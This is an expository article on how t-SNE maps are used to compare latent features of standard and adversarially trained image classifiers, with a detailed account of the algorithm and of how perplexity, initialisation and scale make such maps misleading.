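# Using t-SNE to see how adversarial training changes a model's latent features, and how such maps mislead

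## Latent features, adversarial training and two-dimensional maps

t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE) is a statistical method for drawing high-dimensional data. It gives each data point a place on a two- or three-dimensional scatter plot, chosen so that close neighbours in the data stay close on the plot as far as possible. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published it in 2008, building on earlier work by Hinton and Sam Roweis, and people now use it in genomics, cancer research, music analysis and much else. In machine learning its main use is to look inside neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its answer, and a t-SNE plot (a *map*, from here on) gives some impression of how those lists lie relative to one another.

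Researchers use many of these maps to study adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to inputs altered to fool it. They plot the network's latent features for ordinary and altered inputs, often with a network trained this way and an ordinary one side by side, and infer the effect of the training from the plots.

### Latent vectors

ResNet-18 is a small image classifier from a family that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its stack of layers turns an image into 512 grids of numbers, and the network averages each grid to get 512 numbers per image. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest sum.

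Those 512 numbers are the image's *latent vector* at that layer, also called its features or representation. Other layers have latent vectors of other lengths, but maps usually use the layer just before the final one (the penultimate layer). The vector is a point in a space with 512 axes, the *original space*, and a map is an attempt to show that space on a flat page.

A ResNet-18's final layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries in the original space of penultimate-layer features. So if the model classifies 95% of its test images correctly, we can infer without a map that flat boundaries separate the classes fairly well in that space.

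### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. The unmodified input is the *clean example*. A budget, ε, limits the change; in the most common setting, no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range, a change people can rarely see.

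To find such a change, an attacker with access to the network computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is) with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows which direction to change each pixel to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

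Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) attacked a 28-layer network that classified about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. A 100-step attack with ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

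min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, S is the set of changes the budget allows, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner part is a search for the worst change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make the resulting loss small. In practice this search is approximate. For each batch of images, the trainer runs a short PGD attack against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked images in place of the originals.

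For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 pixel values each, with a total budget of 8. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, while the wider of their two network designs reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. *Robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget.

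Attacks with the same budget can still differ a lot in how much they reduce accuracy. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 8/255, their undefended networks lost 23 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full ε, but only 5.5 points to an attack that scales the gradient so that only the most sensitive pixel moves that far.

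The label "adversarially trained" is similarly imprecise. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only against FGSM, with a large perturbation budget, learned to handle the narrow set of changes FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. Plots in two papers may therefore both carry the label yet show networks with very little in common.

### Two tools that work in the original space

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the data along the first two directions gives a flat picture. This can hide structure because points far apart in the original space may overlap, but it doesn't bend the data, and the same fixed formula places every point.

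How much variance a projection onto two principal components leaves out depends on the data. According to *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on microbial genetics, two components often hold over 95% of the variance. In photographs, the variance is spread over more components. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 components of the CIFAR-10 pixels hold about 72% of the variance, and that all those after the first 512 hold about 2%. The same experiments suggest that the components with the most variance help little in classifying new images, while some with very little variance help a good deal.

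PCA is also useful without a plot. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, counted how many principal components are needed to explain 95% of the variance in a ResNet-18's 512 latent features, a rough estimate of how many dimensions the network uses. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) measured how many of a ResNet-18 layer's leading components simple classifiers need to predict the class with accuracy within a tenth of its best.

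A *linear probe* tests directly whether groups are separable. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a network and trained a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the label from one layer's latent vectors h. Only W and b are learned, and the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. On ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the probe's error on a thousand-class task fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

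A probe's labels need not be the classes. To test whether a layer distinguishes clean from adversarial inputs, a researcher can train a probe to tell them apart. With many features and few examples, a probe can memorise its training data, so it should be judged only by its error on fresh data. Its success also need not result from the network's training. In a small digit classifier with random weights, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through the untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An untrained network is therefore a sensible baseline for both probes and maps.

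### How researchers make the maps and what they conclude

Valentim and colleagues followed a typical procedure. They set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, attacked those that the network classified correctly, and fed the clean and attacked versions through the network up to a chosen layer. They recorded the latent vectors, ran t-SNE on them, and coloured the points by true class in some plots and by clean or attacked in others. They then repeated the mapping for other layers. Both of their networks were undefended. To study adversarial training, researchers follow the same procedure with a standard network and an adversarially trained one, then compare the maps side by side. They usually generate new adversarial examples against each network, so the two maps do not contain the same attacked images.

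People conclude from maps like these that a network separates the classes, that clean and adversarial inputs land in the same place or in different places, or that one training method gives a better latent space than another.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows the 16-number latent vectors of cat and automobile pictures on two separate maps, one for an untrained network and one for the same network after training. The untrained map looks like a jumble and the trained one has two clumps, which the book takes as evidence that the classes "genuinely live in different neighborhoods" of the latent space. The book also reports that a point's nearest neighbour has the same label 62% of the time on the untrained map and 78% on the trained one. If the two classes are equally large, chance would give about 50%, so the untrained map already separates them slightly, and more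 than a fifth of the points on the trained map still have a nearest neighbour from the other class. These percentages are based on positions on the map, so they support the book's description of the picture, but a probe on the 16 numbers would have been a better test of the claim about the latent space.

Claims about clean and adversarial inputs differ in how much they depend on the t-SNE map. *STROKE* (2026), which presents an attack on a small part of the image, plots the ResNet-50 features of clean images in one panel and those of attacked images in another. The attacked points look more dispersed, but the paper treats this only as suggestive because t-SNE gives "only a qualitative view" of the features. A figure in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) depends less on the map. It is a three-dimensional plot of ResNet-18 features, with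 the t-SNE coordinates on the horizontal axes and the network's confidence in its answer as the height. Confidence is near 1.0 for clean CIFAR-10 images and for many images from an older attack. The heights come directly from the network's output, so this part of the reading would hold even if the t-SNE layout were meaningless.

Ranking training methods is the most demanding use of a map. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) concludes that its improved detector "learns a more discriminative feature space" because real and synthetic images form compact groups on that detector's map and overlap on the baseline's. The baseline also had lower accuracy and recall, so the scores had already ranked the detectors, and the map can only add a guess at the reason. The more robust network also may not have the tidier map. Ramesh and colleagues mapped CIFAR-10 images with UMAP,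 a relative of t-SNE, and found the classes harder to tell apart in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one.

### Joint and separate maps

The comparisons a reader can validly make depend on how many groups of vectors each map was fitted to. A *joint map* is fitted to several groups together, such as clean and adversarial vectors from one layer. Separate maps are each fitted to one group.

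t-SNE has no formula that turns a given vector into a given position. It shifts all the points of one fit around until their neighbour relations on the page resemble those in the data, and only the distances between points enter into this. Rotate the finished map, mirror it or slide it sideways, and it is exactly as good a solution as before. Whole groups may also end up in a different arrangement when someone runs the method again. A coordinate therefore has no meaning outside its own fit. If a picture of a cat sits at the top left of a clean map and at the bottom right of a separately fitted adversarial map, nothing follows about how far the attack moved its latent vector.

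Clean and adversarial vectors from the same layer of a single network share the same axes, so the distance between them is well defined and a joint map can show both.

Comparing two networks is harder because their latent vectors do not share axes. As Alain and Bengio note, neurons in two separately trained copies of the same design may have entirely different roles. Swapping the third and two-hundredth of the 512 numbers in a ResNet-18's latent vectors, along with the weights applied to them, changes nearly every vector but leaves the network's answer to every image the same. A joint map of a standard and an adversarially trained network could easily show two separate clusters because of mismatched axes alone.

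Scale differs between networks too. Ismalej and colleagues measured the typical distance between two clean images in the penultimate layer and got about 31 for their standard networks, but about 23 for networks trained against FGSM at ε = 16/255. In those FGSM-trained networks, an FGSM attack moved a vector by 3.4 on average, or 0.145 of the typical distance. The same shift would be 0.11 of the typical distance in the standard networks. Ismalej and colleagues therefore divide every shift by the network's own typical distance before comparing networks. t-SNE maps have no common scale, so a one-centimetre gap on one map may represent a larger or smaller distance than the same gap on another.

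A joint map of one network avoids all these problems but can still mislead. Ismalej and colleagues made three-dimensional joint maps with M-PHATE, a different method, which links each clean point to its adversarial twin. They checked how often the clean twin was among an adversarial point's ten nearest clean neighbours. On the maps of networks trained with the scaled-gradient attack at ε = 16/255, this held for 55% of the points, averaged over three attacks. In the original 64-dimensional space, it held for every point when the same networks faced the attack they had trained on. That attack is the mildest of the three, so comparing this result with the 55% average is not entirely fair. But for networks trained with FGSM, the harshest of the three, it still held for 99% of the points in the original space under FGSM. The reduction to three dimensions, more than the attack, therefore probably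 separated many of the pairs.

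## How t-SNE computes a map

t-SNE first turns the distances between latent vectors into a table of numbers that express how strongly each pair of points counts as neighbours. It builds a second table of the same kind from the positions on the page, then moves the points until the second table resembles the first as closely as it can manage. The steps and formulas below come from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. Later software computes them faster but has kept the same basic method.

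Write x₁, …, xₙ for the latent vectors of n inputs and y₁, …, yₙ for their positions on the map.

### Affinities in the original space

For each point i, t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on xᵢ and uses the height of the curve at every other point as a measure of closeness:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, σᵢ is the width of the curve around point i, and the sum runs over every point k other than i. Dividing by the sum makes the values for a given i add up to 1. So pⱼ|ᵢ, the *affinity* of j to i, is the probability of picking j as a random neighbour of i when each point's chance is proportional to the height of the curve there. A point's affinity to itself is zero.

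Affinities fall off steeply with distance. The curve is at 61% of its full height at a distance of one width, about 1% at three widths, and less than 0.001% at five.

The width therefore decides which points count as neighbours at all. No single width would suit a whole dataset, because a value that takes in a handful of neighbours in a dense region may take in none in a sparse one. t-SNE instead finds a separate σᵢ for every point from one number that the user chooses, the *perplexity*:

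Perp(Pᵢ) = 2^H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ log₂ pⱼ|ᵢ

Pᵢ is the list of affinities around point i, and H is its Shannon entropy in bits, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If k points share the probability equally and the rest get none, the entropy is log₂ k and the perplexity is k. If the shares are unequal, the perplexity need not be a whole number. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe it as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours and give 5 to 50 as typical values.

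A wider curve always spreads the probability more evenly, so the entropy rises with σᵢ and normally only one width gives the required value. The algorithm finds that width by binary search. It tries a width, checks whether the entropy is above or below log₂ of the perplexity, and halves the remaining range.

If a point has three others at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the perplexity is set to 2, the entropy must be log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A width σ of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.72, which is too low, and a width of 2 gives 2.79, which is too high. The midpoint, 1.5, gives 2.47, so the right width lies between 1 and 1.5. Halving the interval repeatedly gives σ ≈ 1.1555, so 2σ² ≈ 2.67.

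| Squared distance | Height of the curve, exp(−distance² / 2.67) | Affinity p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| 9 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.174 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The affinities are about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04, which gives the required entropy of 1 bit. This is equivalent to having two equally likely neighbors, because the probability is spread unevenly over the three points.

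### One affinity for each pair

The affinity of j to i usually differs from that of i to j. Suppose the three neighbours in the example lie in directions at right angles to one another from the original point. By Pythagoras, the furthest neighbour is then at a squared distance of 9 from the original point, and 10 and 13 from the other two neighbours. The same search, run around the furthest neighbour, gives a width of about 0.75 and an affinity of 0.69 for the original point, compared with only 0.04 in the other direction.

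The most isolated point has the narrower curve because only the differences between its squared distances matter, so 9, 10 and 13 give the same affinities as 0, 1 and 4. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to construct misleading datasets.

To get one number per pair, t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points:

pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n

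With four points, pᵢⱼ is (0.04 + 0.69) / 8 = 0.09 for the original point and the outlying one, and 0.18 for the original point and its nearest neighbour. The pᵢⱼ sum to 1 over all ordered pairs.

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average to handle outliers. If every point had the same width, an outlier would have tiny affinities to everything, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result. With the average, every point's affinities add up to more than 1/2n, however remote the point is. An adversarial example whose latent vector lies far from the rest will therefore still have neighbours on the map.

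The exact values of the affinities seem to matter much less than which pairs have a nonzero one. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) replaced the Gaussian values with a single constant between each point and its 15 nearest neighbours, and zero for all other pairs. Their map of 70,000 MNIST digits was almost identical to the default one. In practice, then, t-SNE uses little more from the original space than a list of each point's nearest neighbours.

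### Affinities on the page, and the crowding problem

Stochastic neighbor embedding (SNE), the older method that t-SNE builds on, used Gaussian curves in the map as well as in the original space. Points in its maps tended to pile up in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton attribute this to the *crowding problem*, their term for a flat map having too little room for points at moderate distances.

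In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the data are evenly spread, a point has about a thousand times as many others within distance 2 as within distance 1. In a two-dimensional map, doubling the radius of a disc only quadruples its area. The map would need a disc of radius 32, instead of 2, to give all those points as much room as the nearest ones have. A map that gets the small distances right must therefore put moderately distant points much too far out. In SNE, each of these points exerts a slight inward pull, and there are so many of them that their combined pull crushes the map towards its centre and closes the gaps between natural groups.

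t-SNE answers this with a different curve on the page, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Z is the sum of w over all ordered pairs of different points, so the qᵢⱼ also add up to 1. Every point has the same curve here, with no width to set.

This curve has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. In SNE, two points at distance d on the page had a similarity of exp(−d²) before normalisation, which falls to a hundredth of its maximum at d = 2.1 and to a ten-thousandth at d = 3.0. With the t-distribution, the corresponding distances are 9.9 and 100. A pair with a modest affinity can therefore sit far apart on the page and still match that affinity, so the many small inward pulls disappear and moderately distant points have enough room.

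Van der Maaten and Hinton describe an earlier remedy tried by Cook and colleagues (2007), who set a minimum similarity between any two points on the map. This made all distant points repel one another slightly. But if two parts of a cluster drifted apart early on, almost all of their similarity came from that minimum, and no force remained to bring them back together. The t-distribution has no such minimum, so neighbours that are far apart on the map still attract each other.

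The heavier tail gives points more room, but a two-dimensional map still can't reproduce every set of distances possible in ten dimensions. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) examines larger equidistant sets. Their affinities are all equal, so an exact match needs equal distances between all pairs, which more than three points on a page can have only if they are all in the same spot. The resulting map matches the affinities exactly but contains no information. The paper also describes a dataset that no map can match well. Any two of its points are at right angles as seen from the origin, with half the points at distance 1 and half at distance 2. If all the curves have the same fixed width, the mismatch stays above a positive constant however many points there are.

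### The objective

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two tables with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

C is zero if the tables agree and positive otherwise. The data fix the p values, so t-SNE can lower C only by changing the positions y.

The sum penalizes separating two true neighbours much more than placing two distant points close together. Suppose two true neighbours have p = 0.01 and the map puts them so far apart that q = 0.0001. With natural logarithms, their term in the sum is 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046. If two points that are far apart in the original data have p = 0.0001 and the map puts them close together, with q = 0.01, their term is 0.0001 × ln 0.01, or about −0.0005, which lowers the sum slightly.

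The second mistake still carries a penalty, because the q values must add up to 1, so a larger q for the strangers leaves less for other pairs. Adding q − p to each pair's term accounts for this without changing the total, since the p values also add up to 1. The separated neighbours then contribute 0.036 and the strangers 0.009, about a quarter as much. If the neighbours move even further apart, to q = 0.000001, their contribution rises to 0.082, and it keeps rising with distance. The strangers' contribution can never exceed their q, which is 0.01 here.

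In search-engine terms, this objective favours *recall*, the share of a point's true neighbours that remain its neighbours on the map, over *precision*, the share of its map neighbours that are true ones. *Optimizing the Information Retrieval Trade-off in Data Visualization Using α-Divergence* (2015) shows that minimising SNE's version of the objective amounts to maximising recall. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) interprets t-SNE's objective similarly, using a smoothed form of recall. So if adversarial points land among the clean points of another class on a joint map, the latent vectors may be less mixed than they look, because the objective penalises false neighbours fairly lightly.

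### Attraction and repulsion

To lower C, the algorithm needs to know how it changes as each point moves. Since log qᵢⱼ = log wᵢⱼ − log Z and the p values add up to 1, the cost splits into parts:

C = constant − Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Z

The middle part falls when points with a high affinity move closer together. The last part falls when Z shrinks, which happens when points move apart, whether they are neighbours or not. Differentiating with respect to the position of point i gives the gradient:

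∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − 4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

The vector yᵢ − yⱼ points from j towards i. The algorithm moves each point against the gradient, so the first sum draws i towards its neighbours and the second pushes it away from every other point. For a single pair the two forces cancel when p equals q. If p is larger the pair attracts, and if q is larger it repels. (The pseudocode in the 2008 paper adds the gradient, which would take the points uphill. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, write the step with the minus sign it needs.)

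The attraction also reaches farther than the repulsion. For a pair at distance d on the page, the attraction is proportional to p × d / (1 + d²) and the repulsion to d / (Z × (1 + d²)²). If d grows from 1 to 10 while the rest of the map stays the same, the attraction falls to about a fifth of its value and the repulsion to less than a two-hundredth. This long-range attraction lets t-SNE reunite two parts of a cluster that have drifted apart.

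t-SNE also strongly repels dissimilar points that come close together in the map. When van der Maaten and Hinton plotted the forces for SNE, the strongest attraction was about 19 and the strongest repulsion about 1. The two are much closer in strength in t-SNE, so it still tolerates some misplaced dissimilar points, but less than SNE does.

### Early exaggeration and local minima

The algorithm starts by placing the points at random around the centre of the map, with a variance of 0.0001 in each direction. From there, Van der Maaten and Hinton took 1,000 steps against the gradient. They added momentum, so each step also repeats part of the previous one, and the points move faster along directions in which the gradient stays the same.

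Without a further step, clusters would often block one another. A cluster that starts on the wrong side of another must pass through it to reach similar points, and once both have spread out, repulsion prevents that. *Early exaggeration* addresses this by multiplying all the pᵢⱼ by a constant at the start. The 2008 paper used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and Böhm and colleagues give 12 for the first 250 as the modern default. The q values still add up to 1, so nearly all of them are now too small to match their targets, and the optimisation concentrates on the largest affinities. *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024) notes that this strengthens attraction by a constant factor and leaves repulsion unchanged. Natural groups contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past one another. When the factor returns to 1, they expand again.

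Linderman and Steinerberger proved that early exaggeration works on data with well-separated clusters. If the exaggeration factor is about a tenth of the number of points and the step size is about 1, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball on the map. The usual defaults also satisfy the theorem's conditions for up to roughly 20,000 points. When they ran t-SNE with their settings on 10,000 MNIST digits, essentially all of the grouping happened during early exaggeration, and the remaining steps rearranged the groups. The theorem assumes that the data have clusters, so readers cannot use it to infer from clumps on a map that the latent vectors form clusters. It also covers only the early stage, and in Li and Mossel's experiments, the map at the end of that stage differed considerably from the final one.

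Even with early exaggeration, t-SNE finds only a *local minimum*, an arrangement that no small movement of the points can improve, though a very different arrangement might have a lower cost. The cost is a convex function of the q values but not of the positions, so there are many such minima, and the random start determines which one the algorithm reaches. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard implementation on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start left parts of the line interlocked in the map, and the later steps could not untangle them. A Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up into a spiral, came out knotted. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) treats early exaggeration as essential for a consistent map, especially from a random start, but these examples show that it doesn't guarantee one.

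Van der Maaten and Hinton accept that maps may differ from run to run and call this a major weakness of t-SNE. They argue, however, that the quality of the minima varies little, and that a local minimum of a good objective can be more useful than the global minimum of a poor one. For points drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere, with one fixed width for all the curves, Li and Mossel prove that the global minimum squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny ball. They raise the possibility that t-SNE makes useful pictures of such data because it stops at a good local minimum before reaching the global one. But their own experiments mostly favour another explanation, in which the groups separate within the small ball but lose their inner structure.

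The 2008 paper also defends running t-SNE several times and keeping the best map, arguing that the aim is to see structure in the data at hand and there is no held-out test to contaminate. This is reasonable for exploring one dataset, but less so for comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one. If a researcher keeps the tidiest of ten maps for one network and the first map for the other, part of the difference between the maps comes from that selection.

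### What the objective leaves out

t-SNE can preserve neighbourhoods very well. Van der Maaten and Hinton labelled MNIST digits by their nearest neighbour and got 5.75% wrong in the original 784 dimensions, but only 5.13% wrong on a two-dimensional map. They made this map with a variant that computes affinities from random walks through all 60,000 digits, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. Either way, the classes were slightly easier to tell apart on the page than in the pixels, which is helpful for finding groups and awkward for judging how separate they were to begin with.

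The objective has no term for other properties of the data, such as the distance between groups. At five widths from a point, the Gaussian curve has fallen to about four millionths of its full height, and at ten widths it is far lower. Both give an affinity of practically zero, so doubling the distance between two well-separated groups leaves the affinities almost unchanged. In the map, the objective only requires the groups to be apart. How far apart they are, and which groups are neighbors, depends largely on repulsion and on the starting positions.

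The map also loses the size and density of a group, because the search for σᵢ removes them. If we multiply the distances in the three-neighbour example by ten, the squared distances become 100, 400 and 900, but the search returns a width of 11.6 instead of 1.16, and the affinities are again 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. A compact group and one ten times as wide can therefore look alike on the map, provided other groups are far enough away. The area a group covers tends to depend more on how many points it has. Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021), in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, found this in maps that arrange cells by gene activity, where densely populated groups took up more space than their internal variety warranted. They built a modified t-SNE that takes density into account. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion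 in nonlinear data embeddings*, nonlinear maps of cells from a developing worm also make some cell types look sparser or denser than they should.

Adversarial training can change these properties. For example, the typical distance between clean images was smaller in Ismalej and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks than in their standard ones. If training only shrank every distance by the same factor, t-SNE would produce the same map before and after. Because t-SNE adjusts its widths to the spread of the data, the dispersed look of the attacked points in *STROKE* doesn't show that their vectors lie further apart in the original space.

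## How perplexity, starting positions and Barnes-Hut change the map

A t-SNE map depends on the perplexity, the points' starting positions, the step size, and how coarsely the algorithm approximates the forces. The software has defaults for all of these, so a researcher can easily draw a map without thinking about them.

Perplexity has the most effect on which points end up together, because it changes the affinities and therefore the objective. Step size, momentum and early exaggeration do not change the objective, as Li and Mossel point out, and affect only which local minimum the algorithm reaches and how quickly. The starting positions don't change the objective either, but they have a large effect on where whole groups sit relative to one another. The Barnes-Hut approximation of the forces has the least effect, at least at its usual setting.

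### Perplexity on data with a known shape

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped small artificial datasets at several perplexities between 2 and 100. They knew each dataset's true shape, so they could see how t-SNE had changed it.

Wattenberg and colleagues began with two well-separated clusters in a plane. At perplexities from 5 to 50 the map showed two clusters, though with very different shapes. At 2, small local variations dominated, and at 100 the clusters merged because the perplexity exceeded the number of neighbours available. A point in a set of n has only n − 1 others, so its perplexity can't exceed n − 1. If the user sets a higher value, the width σ grows without limit during the search and every other point becomes an equally strong neighbour, so the affinities no longer depend on the data. Stopping after 10 to 120 steps also distorted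 the map, making the clusters look like lines or single points. To avoid this, the researchers ran most of their other maps for 5,000 steps.

In one test with two clusters, one was ten times as spread out as the other, but they looked about the same size on the map because t-SNE sets a separate Gaussian width for each point, wider where points are sparse.

In a test on three round clusters of 50 points, with one gap five times as wide as another, t-SNE showed the distances between clusters correctly only at some perplexities. At perplexity 50 the map showed the uneven gaps. At lower values the clusters looked equally far apart, and at 100 the gaps were right but one cluster was much too small. With 200 points in each cluster, no perplexity up to 100 gave a good map, though a perplexity of 200 recovers the gaps. The best value therefore depends on how many points each group has, and a dataset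 with groups of very different sizes may not have a single good value.

Part of the distortion at high perplexities occurs because t-SNE uses a different width for each point in the data but the same curve for every point in the map. A Gaussian variant of SNE that uses the data widths in the map as well shows these three clusters correctly at almost any perplexity. This works because the data are already two-dimensional, whereas a width measured among 512-dimensional latent vectors has no obvious equivalent in a two-dimensional map.

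Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, so the data had no separate groups. At perplexity 2, the map still showed tight clumps. At this setting, each point has a strong affinity to only a couple of others, and in any random sample some points happen to lie closer together than the rest. t-SNE pulls these chance neighbours together, and repulsion clears a space around them. Dozens of small, sharp clumps in a low-perplexity map of latent vectors could therefore be due entirely to chance.

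At perplexity 30 the same points spread out almost evenly. Points from a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions lie close to the surface of a sphere, at roughly equal spacing, and Wattenberg and colleagues argue that t-SNE's even spread conveys this better than any linear projection could.

In the test closest to an adversarial setting, 75 points in 50 dimensions formed a tight cluster, surrounded by 75 others spread 50 times as widely. At perplexity 30, the map correctly put the small cluster inside the large one but drew the small one far too big. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure. If an attack scattered a class's vectors widely around its compact clean vectors, a joint map might show a similar ring.

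### Choosing a perplexity for real data

Wattenberg and colleagues built all of these simple datasets to make a point. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, object that the tests don't show how to avoid the same mistakes with real data, which may have thousands of dimensions and whose true shape nobody knows in advance. They built an interactive tool that shows, among other things, how well each part of a map preserves its neighbourhoods and how dense the original data were there. They leave the problem of clumps in random data to future work.

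Noise makes perplexity harder to choose. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) added noise to linked rings and ran t-SNE 40 times at each perplexity. It scored the maps for trustworthiness, which falls when neighbours on the map were not neighbours in the data. A perplexity of 40 scored best against the noisy data, but 80 scored best against the original rings, and of the two, only 80 separated the rings. The paper suggests that t-SNE fits the noise when the perplexity is too small. Latent vectors don't come with a noise-free version, so a researcher who tunes the perplexity to make the map match the vectors as closely as possible may settle on too low a value.

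The final cost C doesn't help choose a perplexity either. According to *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity* (2017), it typically falls as the perplexity rises, so the lowest-cost map tends to be the one with the highest perplexity, whether or not it is a good map.

Class labels can also guide the choice of perplexity. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) mapped a dataset with eight classes at the default perplexity of 30 and found that each class split into several pieces. A search for the perplexity at which the neighbour relations best matched the classes gave 606, about twenty times the default. For one troublesome class, the search gave 1,331 or 4,609, depending on a setting of the matching score. *J-PLUS* (2026), which looks for unusual objects in a sky survey, also tuned the perplexity to group objects with similar known classifications, and it calls perplexity the main influence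 on the final map.

Using labels this way is reasonable if the aim is to find new members of known groups, and *J-PLUS* checked its groups against the objects' measured spectra. But if a researcher picks the perplexity that best separates the classes, their separation on the map is no longer evidence that the network separates them. The same is true if the researcher picks a perplexity because it separates clean points from adversarial ones.

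Some maps are less sensitive to perplexity. On a set of about 24,000 mouse brain cells, perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 give similar maps, while 238 pulls related cell types together but loses some fine detail. Small changes within the usual range of 5 to 50 may therefore matter little for a large dataset, and a map that changes a lot between 30 and 50 is somewhat suspect.

### Perplexity and the number of points

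A perplexity of 50 covers a tenth of a dataset of 500 points but only a thousandth of one with 50,000. With more data, each point's 50 nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the same perplexity captures finer detail.

*Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* examines how t-SNE behaves as the number of points n grows. If the perplexity stays roughly constant, the kernel widths shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data. The attractive part of the cost shrinks with the square of the width, but the repulsive part doesn't shrink. Repulsion eventually dominates, so the best map grows without bound instead of approaching a limit. This also happens if the perplexity grows more slowly than n, because the widths still shrink to zero. The paper proposes dividing the attraction by the square of the width to restore the balance.

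How quickly this happens depends heavily on d. If n increases tenfold, the widths fall to 32% of their old value and the attraction to 10% in two-dimensional data, compared with 79% and 63% in ten-dimensional data. The proof also concerns an averaged version of the cost and assumes that the data fill one region without gaps, while a good classifier's latent vectors cluster by class. For maps of a few thousand such vectors, the proof is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

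Other work recommends raising the perplexity in proportion to the size of the dataset. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) derives that the perplexity must be proportional to n − 1 to keep the widths stable. *Navigating Perplexity* (Skrodzki, Chaves de Plaza and colleagues, 2023) also describes a linear relationship between perplexity and dataset size. By that rule, perplexity 5 on 1,000 images corresponds to perplexity 50 on 10,000. If two papers both use a perplexity of 30, one with 1,000 test images and the other with 10,000, their settings effectively differ by a factor of ten.

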